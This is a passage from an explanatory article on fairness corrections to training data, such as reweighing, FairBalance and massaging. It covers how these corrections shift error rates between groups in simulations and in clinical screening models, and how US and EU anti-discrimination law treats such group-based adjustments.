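Reweighing gives both sexes the overall acceptance rate of 60%, while FairBalance gives both 50%, whatever the overall rate.

If the model can tell the sexes apart, these weights again have the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each sex. Let n be the size of a group, n₊ and n₋ its numbers of + and − labels, and q a person's chance of a +. Accepting the person gives the smaller weighted error when q × n/n₊ is at least (1 − q) × n/n₋, which simplifies to q ≥ n₊/n. The threshold is therefore the group's acceptance rate in the training data, here 40% for women and 80% for men. Reweighing gave thresholds of 31% and 73%.

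Yu and colleagues justify the weights by proving that, for logistic regression, equalized odds requires every group to have the same weighted ratio of + to − labels, at least if the model makes some errors. Reweighing also meets this condition, which helps explain why it often narrows gaps in error rates even though Kamiran and Calders designed it for parity. If the ratio is exactly 1:1, the average scores of people who deserve a + and people who deserve a − also add up to 1 in each group.

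This guarantee is weaker than equalized odds. Suppose deserving people score an average of 0.8 and undeserving people 0.2 in one group, while the averages in the other are 0.7 and 0.3. Both pairs add up to 1, so the guarantee holds, but the model separates deserving from undeserving people better in the first group. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee equalized odds, even on the training data.

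They tested it with logistic regression on eight datasets, using 30 random splits of each into training and test data. The table gives the five datasets with the largest differences. The gap is the largest difference in false negative rate between any two groups, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Accuracy: no weights | Reweighing | FairBalance | Gap: no weights | Reweighing | FairBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
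| Adult | 85% | 84% | 81% | 19 | 17 | 8 |
| COMPAS | 67% | 67% | 66% | 23 | 11 | 7 |
| Bank marketing | 90% | 90% | 84% | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| German Credit | 76% | 75% | 72% | 25 | 12 | 21 |
| Credit card default | 81% | 81% | 69% | 4 | 1 | 17 |

FairBalance did well on Adult and COMPAS, but on the credit card data it quadrupled the gap and lowered accuracy by 12 points. Yu and colleagues still recommend it, mainly because it was always among the best methods on a measure that averages the gaps in both kinds of error and uses scores instead of decisions. The false negative gap on the credit card data shrank from 8 points to 2 when measured with scores.

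The thresholds probably explain the contradiction. Most of the cardholders repaid, so FairBalance classed people as safe only if their chance of repaying was above their group's already high average. Many people's chances are close to that average, so small differences in their scores change the decision. The model ranked people about as well as before, which supports the claim that FairBalance works "without much, if any damage to the utility". But a bank that followed the model's decisions would turn away many more customers who would have repaid.

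González Zelaya's PARDS method lets the user set each group's favourable rate in the training data with a single number, d. At d = 1 the rates stay as they are, at d = 0 both groups get the midpoint of their rates, and at d = −1 the groups swap rates. PARDS reaches the chosen rates by deleting records, duplicating them or creating artificial ones. On the Adult dataset, with random deletion, the model predicted high incomes at the same rate for women and men only at d = −0.58. At that setting, about 26% of women in the training data have high incomes, up from 11%, and about 15% of men do, down from 30%. Preferential sampling needed only d = 0.18. Across three datasets, accuracy fell by less than 4% even at the strongest setting. Equal false negative rates required less correction than equal acceptance rates, so a user who corrects until acceptance rates are equal will make the model wrongly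 reject a larger share of deserving people in the favoured group than in the other.

### Simulations with accurate labels

Ionescu and colleagues measured this shift in errors in 2026. They used simulated data, where every label is correct by construction, because labels in hospital or hiring records may be wrong. Here the label + means that a person has a condition, so a false negative is a missed case.

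Ionescu and colleagues simulated six conditions, each 3,000 times. Each dataset had 10,000 records, with group A making up 20% or 50% of them and group B the rest. About 10% of people in group B were cases, compared with 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A. Three other attributes also affected the label but were unrelated to group. Among people with the same values of these attributes, being in group A roughly halved the odds of being a case, left them unchanged or roughly doubled them. Each model trained on 7,000 records, once with weights and once without, then made predictions for the other 3,000 with a threshold of 0.5.

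When the two groups had equal prevalence, reweighing changed almost nothing. When group A was a minority with fewer cases, reweighing had the intended effect with logistic regression. The minority's false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, and the gap between the groups shrank from 15.8 points to 2.6.

The harm was greatest when the minority had more cases. Before reweighing, the model flagged 12.6% of the minority, already below the 13.5% who were actually cases. Afterwards it flagged 11.1%. The share of the minority's cases that it missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about 74% of the narrowing came from the minority's rate getting worse. The majority's rate fell only from about 41% to 39%.

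These rates imply that reweighing hardly changed the total number of missed cases. Among 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 belong to the minority, the model misses about 16 more cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority after reweighing. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would not notice this shift, because accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every condition.

Ionescu and colleagues repeated the tests with five other classifiers. The table gives the change in a group's false negative rate after reweighing, in percentage points:

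| Classifier | Minority with more cases | Majority with more cases | Minority with fewer cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +6.1 | +2.0 | −11.2 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | +6.2 | +2.1 | −11.5 |
| Neural network | +5.8 | +1.9 | −10.9 |
| Random forest | +5.0 | +1.4 | −7.5 |
| Decision tree | +4.5 | +2.3 | −4.3 |
| Gradient boosting | +3.9 | +1.4 | −5.4 |

The decision tree gave the worst result for fairness. Without weights, its false negative rates for a minority with more cases and for the majority differed by 0.3 points. Reweighing reversed the gap and widened it to 4.3 points, almost entirely by raising the minority's rate.

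### Why the smaller group moves most

The weights themselves explain who loses. Let p be the overall prevalence and r the prevalence in one group. A case in that group gets the weight p/r, and a non-case gets (1 − p)/(1 − r). If a person's true risk is q, their odds of being a case are q/(1 − q). Weighting multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two weights:

[p/(1 − p)] / [r/(1 − r)]

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so reweighing shifts the log-odds of everyone in the group by the same amount:

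shift = ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[r/(1 − r)]

Reweighing moves each group's prevalence toward the overall average. The larger group contributes most of the records, so the average is closer to its prevalence than to the smaller group's.

If a minority makes up 20% of patients and has a prevalence of 13.5%, and the majority has a prevalence of 10%, the overall prevalence is 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 10.7%. Reweighing then shifts the minority's predicted log-odds by ln(0.107/0.893) − ln(0.135/0.865) = −0.26 and the majority's by +0.08. With a decision threshold of 50%, the model now flags minority patients at a true risk of 57% and majority patients at 48%. It would flag a majority patient with a 50% risk but not a minority patient with a 55% risk, who is more likely to be ill.

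The same calculation for each group with the higher prevalence gives:

| Group's share of records | Its prevalence | Overall prevalence | Shift | True risk needed | Rise in false negative rate | More missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5% | 10.7% | −0.26 | 57% | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5% | 11.8% | −0.16 | 54% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% | 10% | 8.5% | −0.18 | 54% | 5.3 points | 53 |
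| 80% | 10% | 9.4% | −0.07 | 52% | 2.0 points | 20 |

The two groups that make up half the records have similar shifts but different increases in missed cases. Ionescu and colleagues explain that the group with 10% prevalence had more cases near the threshold, so a similar shift changed more decisions.

The formula is exact only for a logistic regression with a large sample, no penalty and the group as an input. Kamiran and Calders would leave the group out, and hospitals increasingly leave out race. Ionescu and colleagues warn that reweighing may then have a different effect, because other attributes will act as proxies for the group. Leaving the group out would not have protected the minority in their simulations, where no other attribute reveals it. The model would assign the same risk to minority and majority patients whose other attributes match, although the minority patient's odds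 are twice as high.

### Postpartum depression

In these simulations the group with more cases is the favoured group, but in society that group may be disadvantaged. Ionescu and colleagues had an example from their own hospital, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, which screens all patients for depression after a live birth.

Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, used the records of 19,430 patients to predict who would screen positive. The odds of screening positive were higher for patients from racial and ethnic minorities than for non-Hispanic white patients, 1.47 times as high on one questionnaire and 1.38 times on another. Without reweighing, the models' false negative rate was 18.4 percentage points lower for minority patients than for white patients. Reweighing gave more weight to white patients who had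 screened positive, and the rate became 1.8 points higher for minority patients. The difference in how often the models flagged the two groups fell from 23.8 points to 2.2.

This is a success by the standard of equal error rates, since the original models had missed white patients far more often. But Wong and colleagues warn that reweighing can "rebias" a model against certain groups. Elsewhere, minority women are less likely to be screened and less likely to receive follow-up care, so a model that flags them less readily may add to an existing disadvantage. The published averages are differences between groups, so it is unclear how much of the change came from missing more minority patients and how much from missing fewer white ones. The models also performed poorly, and reweighing made them slightly worse.

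*Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* (2023) reports a similar reversal. The model initially detected pain after surgery in patients who didn't speak English at 0.91 times the rate for English speakers, which the researchers did not regard as bias. After they reweighed by language, the ratio was 1.35. Reweighing by neighbourhood deprivation also made the model less fair by race.

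### When the labels undercount one group

Many hospitals don't screen everyone, so their records show who received a diagnosis or treatment, not who was ill. In *Preparing for the bedside*, Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) evaluated a postpartum depression model that a New York hospital was preparing to use. The hospital's 2019 records showed depression less than half as often in non-white patients as in white patients. Liu and colleagues suspect that these rates reflect treatment more than illness. In a second dataset, from a research network, the two groups had almost the same rate.

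If doctors overlook depression in non-white patients, reweighing may correct part of their error. The review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports a postpartum depression model in which reweighing raised one racial group's rate of positive predictions from 31% to 79% of the other's and cut the gap in the share of cases found from 19 percentage points to 2. Another review, *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), describes a study of patients on Medicaid, US insurance for people with low incomes, in which reweighing reduced bias between Black and white patients more than removing race did.

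How much of an undercount reweighing corrects depends on the size of the undercount. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the population, the true prevalence of a condition is 13.5% in the minority and 10% in the majority, and clinics record every majority case but only half of the minority cases. The recorded prevalence is then 6.75% in the minority and 9.35% overall. Reweighing raises the log-odds of the minority's recorded prevalence by 0.35, but undoing the undercount would take an increase of 0.77, so reweighing corrects a little under half of it.

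If clinics record 80% of the minority's cases, reweighing is worse than no correction. The recorded prevalence is then 10.8%, still above the majority's, so reweighing lowers the predicted risk of a group whose cases the records already undercount. The formula uses only recorded rates, which can be the same for a healthy group with good records and a sick group with poor ones. Choosing the right correction therefore requires outside evidence about the true rates.

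Liu and colleagues tried to supply such evidence in some versions by calculating the weights from a published estimate that one in seven new mothers has postpartum depression. But a single figure for everyone doesn't show how much each group's cases are undercounted. Even a questionnaire that every patient answers may not show this. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses.

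### Parity reached by making a group worse off

A gap between two groups closes if the worse-off group improves or the better-off group declines, and both changes score equally well on most fairness measures. Philosophers call the second levelling down, and usually object that it harms some people without helping anyone. The decision tree in the simulations comes close to this, since the minority's missed cases rose by 4.5 points while the majority's stayed about the same. The minority's only gain was fewer false alarms.

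A fairness measure may reveal little about such losses, as in the case of Liu and colleagues' hospital model. On the 2019 data, the original model found 95% of recorded cases, while the three reweighed versions found between 66% and 72%. The gap between white and non-white patients was 5.6 points in the original and between 3.0 and 5.6 in the reweighed versions. By that measure, the reweighed versions were as fair as the original or slightly fairer, although they missed about six times as many patients. The weights barely change the overall share of cases, so they can't easily account for such a large drop. The hospital chose a version retrained without race, which found 94%.

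In most of the simulations, reweighing moved harm from one group to another, which is harder to judge than pure levelling down. This transfer may be unavoidable for scarce goods such as university places. It is easier to avoid in medical screening, where examining an extra majority patient doesn't mean overlooking a minority patient unless appointments have run out.

In the simulated minority with more cases, reweighing also reduced false alarms. It led to about 154 fewer flags per 10,000 members, of which 82 would have been correct and about 72 would have been false alarms. If a flag leads to a risky procedure or a visit from social services, avoiding those 72 false alarms is a real benefit. If it leads to a leaflet and a conversation, as in the programme that Liu and colleagues were planning, the 82 missed cases matter far more.

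Ionescu and colleagues suggest separate thresholds that equalize the false negative rates directly, but they did not test them. In their main example, a hospital could leave the minority's false negative rate at 30.7% and lower the majority's threshold until its rate is the same. This would find about 82 more cases among 8,000 majority patients, but it would also cause more false alarms in that group. FairBalance would go further, with thresholds of 13.5% for the minority and 10% for the majority by the formula above. The model would then miss far fewer cases in both groups, but more healthy people in both groups would get false alarms.

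Ionescu and colleagues would still use reweighing where positive predictions ought to be equally common in both groups and there is evidence that bias has produced too many in one group and too few in the other. A history of discriminatory hiring may meet these conditions, but a disease that is more common in one group does not.

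## Whether the law allows group-based changes to training data (2009–2026)

An employer that changes or weights its old hiring records by sex may break the law, even if it has good evidence that the records are biased against women. In the United States, whether the correction is legal depends largely on whether a court sees it as designing a fair hiring test or as treating applicants differently because of their group. The European Union also limits preferences for one sex, but its AI law expressly lets some developers use sensitive data to correct bias.

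### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group without good reason.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Duke Power had required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had little to do with how well anyone did the job. The Court added that Congress had banned discriminatory preference for any group, "minority or majority". Congress added disparate impact to the text of Title VII in 1991.

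In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) describes how a disparate-impact claim proceeds. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

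A worker therefore needs more than a high discrimination score. Suppose the two programmes at the fair university were two jobs with separate hiring. Women's overall hiring rate would be 12 percentage points below men's, but the rates would be equal within each job, so a woman would struggle to name a hiring practice that caused the gap.

A model trained on corrected data could serve as the less discriminatory alternative in a disparate-impact lawsuit. In early tests on census data, such models discriminated much less but were slightly less accurate. A court would have to decide whether the less accurate model was equally effective. An employer who adopted it to avoid a disparate-impact claim might face a disparate-treatment claim from rejected men.

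Public bodies must also comply with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Courts apply their strictest test to government decisions based on race and a less demanding one to those based on sex, so a city would find it harder to justify reweighing by race than by sex.

### Ricci v. DeStefano and the timing of a correction

The Supreme Court considered the conflict between the two kinds of claim in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam. White candidates did better than Black candidates, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued and won by five votes to four.

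The majority held that an employer may discriminate intentionally to avoid disparate impact only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise be liable. A statistical gap is not enough. Even a large discrimination score would not by itself justify a correction, because it doesn't show that the employer would lose a lawsuit. In 2011 a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to sex discrimination.

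The majority also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. Timing may therefore matter a great deal. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, note that courts could read *Ricci* narrowly because New Haven did not announce that it might discard the scores until after the exam, for which many candidates had spent months preparing.

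### The ban on adjusting test scores

Congress restricted one kind of correction in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The *U.S. Code* (2011) forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which government job services ranked each person's aptitude test score only against the scores of people in the same racial group.

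If a hiring model counts as a test, using separate thresholds for women and men almost certainly breaks this rule. The rule's wording applies less clearly to massaging and reweighing. They change data about past applicants, and if the final model doesn't use sex as an input, a woman and a man with the same recorded attributes get the same score.

But a court might look at the effect of changing the data. When other attributes reveal sex, reweighing can work like separate thresholds for men and women, and Lohaus and colleagues found similar behaviour in networks trained on massaged data. In *Ricci*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) also relied on the ban, reasoning that an employer who can't rescore a test by race can't discard it to get a better racial balance. An opponent of reweighing could extend this argument to retraining a model for the same purpose.

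### Claims by members of the majority

Until recently, some courts made reverse discrimination harder to prove than other discrimination. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged that Ohio's youth services department had denied her a promotion and demoted her because of her sexual orientation. The lower courts rejected her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that the department was one of the unusual employers that discriminate against the majority, according to *Ames v. Ohio Dep't of Youth Servs.*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer. Five federal appeals courts applied this rule.

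On 5 June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule that majority-group plaintiffs need stronger evidence of discrimination, as SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* records. A man who loses a job because of a corrected model therefore doesn't need stronger evidence than a woman would, but he still has to prove that the employer treated him worse because of his sex. The employer may have created that evidence itself if it kept both the original and corrected models, because he could ask for his application to be run through each.

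### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give enforcement of this liability low priority and to review pending cases and existing court settlements that relied on it. He also told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides similar state rules.

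In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact part of its rules for organizations that receive federal money. On 9 June 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional. The office argued that disparate impact should be used only to detect intentional discrimination, and that the guidelines pressured employers to make decisions based on race. Three days later it concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, doesn't create disparate-impact liability.

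The EEOC then voted on 29 June to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action (measures that favour an under-represented group). EEOC (2026) said the guidelines conflicted with Title VII and later Supreme Court decisions. The guidelines had protected employers who relied on them in good faith, but that defence ended on 6 July, according to *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) by the law firm Venable.

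An employer could still try to defend reweighing as a voluntary affirmative action plan. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that the EEOC's vote did not reverse the Supreme Court cases that allowed some such plans. *Weber* (1979) allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers. *Johnson* (1987) allowed a county agency to count sex as one factor in promoting a woman over a man with a slightly higher interview score.

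On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in its 1978 Uniform Guidelines, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. These standards included the four-fifths rule, which generally treated a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The commission also voted 2–1 to end a 1966 requirement that companies report their workers' race and sex (Hsu 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). If companies stop recording their workers' race and sex, they won't be able to massage or reweigh their data by either.

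The statute has not changed. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that workers can still bring their own disparate-impact claims, including under state law. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinions also don't bind the courts. Federal agencies are now less likely to pursue an employer over a gap between groups and more likely to object to how the employer closed one, but rejected applicants from either group can still sue.

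### The argument that correcting data is fair test design

In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim (2022) argues that other legal scholars wrongly assume that any model developed with attention to race needs a special justification. She would first ask whether the correction discriminates at all, since the law allows many decisions that take race into account. Kim also denies that an uncorrected algorithm measures merit neutrally, because its developers chose the data and the label, and different choices would have produced different scores. If she is right, a man has no more claim to his score from the uncorrected model than to one from any other version.

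The passage on test design in *Ricci* supports this view. When an employer corrects its training data before using a model, no current applicant has taken a test, earned a score or prepared for a particular version of the model. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, similarly treats changes to training data as a way to find qualified people whom a biased system would miss. The coalition considers disparate-impact law entirely different from affirmative action.

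The argument is weaker once a model is in use. The method by Iosifidis and colleagues, for example, checks the model's decisions on each batch of applicants and corrects the data if the gap is too large. Like New Haven, an employer that used this method would be responding to the results of people it had already assessed, but it would change the decisions only for later applicants.

### The argument that it is treatment by group

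Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang argued in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that courts would probably regard most algorithmic fairness methods as affirmative action. They wanted to find a lawful basis for the methods, as did Bent in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020). Kim objects that both defences concede too much by treating the methods as affirmative action, which requires a strong justification.

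The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, arguing that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and that the victims are the members of the group the change disadvantages. By this reasoning, it doesn't matter whether the employer acts before or after a test, or whether the final model uses race as an input. But the opinion relies partly on a dissent by Justice Alito in a school admissions case that the Supreme Court declined to hear, and the Court itself has not adopted this view.

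Banks and colleagues imagine an employer who finds that its screening model accepts white applicants much more often than Black ones, and retrains it on reweighted data to narrow the gap. They think a court following *Ricci* could call this racial discrimination. They see a further risk in *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 decision on voting districts. They understand its logic to be that only countering intentional discrimination can justify considering race. They oppose this reading of the Constitution but consider it a real possibility.

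If courts adopt it, an uncorrected model would be legally safer than a corrected one in an important respect. A developer who tries to reduce a racial gap takes race into account, while a model that reproduces the gap through stand-ins such as neighbourhood probably doesn't classify people by race in the legal sense.

Ho and Xiang proposed relying on cases about government contracts. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, explains that public agencies have defended preferences for minority-owned contractors by documenting their own past discrimination. The non-profit Partnership on AI likewise recommends linking each correction to documented discrimination by the organization that uses the model. An audit showing that the organization rejected qualified women might meet that standard, but a general claim that society has treated women unfairly would not.

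### Massaging, reweighing and local massaging

Massaging is probably the hardest of the three methods to defend. It selects a man from a list that contains only men and changes his recorded success to a failure. The number of changes depends on the overall gap, whatever caused it, so massaging would relabel people even at the fair university, where there was no discrimination to correct.

A defender could reply that the man keeps his real job, and that his altered record only helps build a test for other people. This reply is most convincing when the labels record biased judgements, as they did at St George's Hospital Medical School, and the organization can prove the bias. If the labels are the results of an old promotion exam, massaging comes close to the practice Congress banned in 1991, though the ban concerns the candidates being selected, not training records.

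Reweighing, like the weighting survey researchers use when a sample contains too few people from one group, leaves every record unchanged. But it keeps each group's total weight the same and changes the group's success rate. Credo AI, a software company, summarizes Kim as concluding that dealing with a dataset's limitations is generally lawful. That could include correcting for too few women, but it is less clear that it includes correcting a dataset with enough women but too few successful ones, unless bias explains the shortage.

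The weights could also create a legal risk. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave applicants from certain minorities 20 extra points. Reweighing also assigns numbers based on group membership, since it counts a successful woman's record for more than a successful man's. A court might distinguish the two because the weights apply to past records, while Michigan gave points to the people it was assessing. The comparison is closer if the final model uses race or sex as an input.

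Local massaging is easier to defend legally because it is meant to correct only the difference that legitimate reasons don't explain. Such a difference is also closer to the evidence of discrimination that the contracting cases require, although an unrecorded qualification could still be the cause.

How much local massaging would correct depends on which explanations for the gap the law accepts. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that background checks and aptitude tests are job-related, so more of the gap would count as explained and less would need correcting. Even a small correction uses sex to decide whose label changes, so anyone who objects to all group-based changes would also reject local massaging. A two-sided version, which also corrects unexplained differences that disadvantage men, would fit better with *Ames*, but someone could still object to losing a favourable label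 because of their sex.

Bent predicted in 2020 that courts would soon have to decide whether employers may use race in an algorithm to counteract disparate impact. In September 2026, Banks and colleagues discussed retraining on reweighted data. They cited *Ricci* and scholars on both sides, but no ruling on the method itself. In the lawsuits over AI hiring tools that they mention, such as *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs allege discrimination by the tools and do not challenge a correction for bias.

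### The European Union

EU law allows some affirmative action, which it usually calls positive action. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a rule in the German state of Bremen that gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women held fewer than half the posts. The court objected that the priority was automatic. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia that made an exception when a man's individual circumstances justified choosing him instead.

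A model that automatically gave women an advantage would resemble the rule in *Kalanke*, while a recruiter who used its score as one part of an individual assessment would be closer to *Marschall*. But both cases involved equally qualified candidates, and a model trained on massaged data may rank a less qualified woman above a more qualified man. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the court rejected a Swedish rule that allowed such a preference. A developer could argue that correcting biased records is not positive action because it only removes discrimination. As in the United States, this argument is stronger for local massaging than for massaging the whole dataset.

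The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to prevent and reduce those biases. Article 10 lets them use specially protected data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the protected data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not in this category, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

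In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems. This would give more developers the information that massaging and reweighing require. It would not settle which changes to training data are lawful, since a developer could lawfully obtain data on ethnicity and still use it to give one group an unlawful preference.
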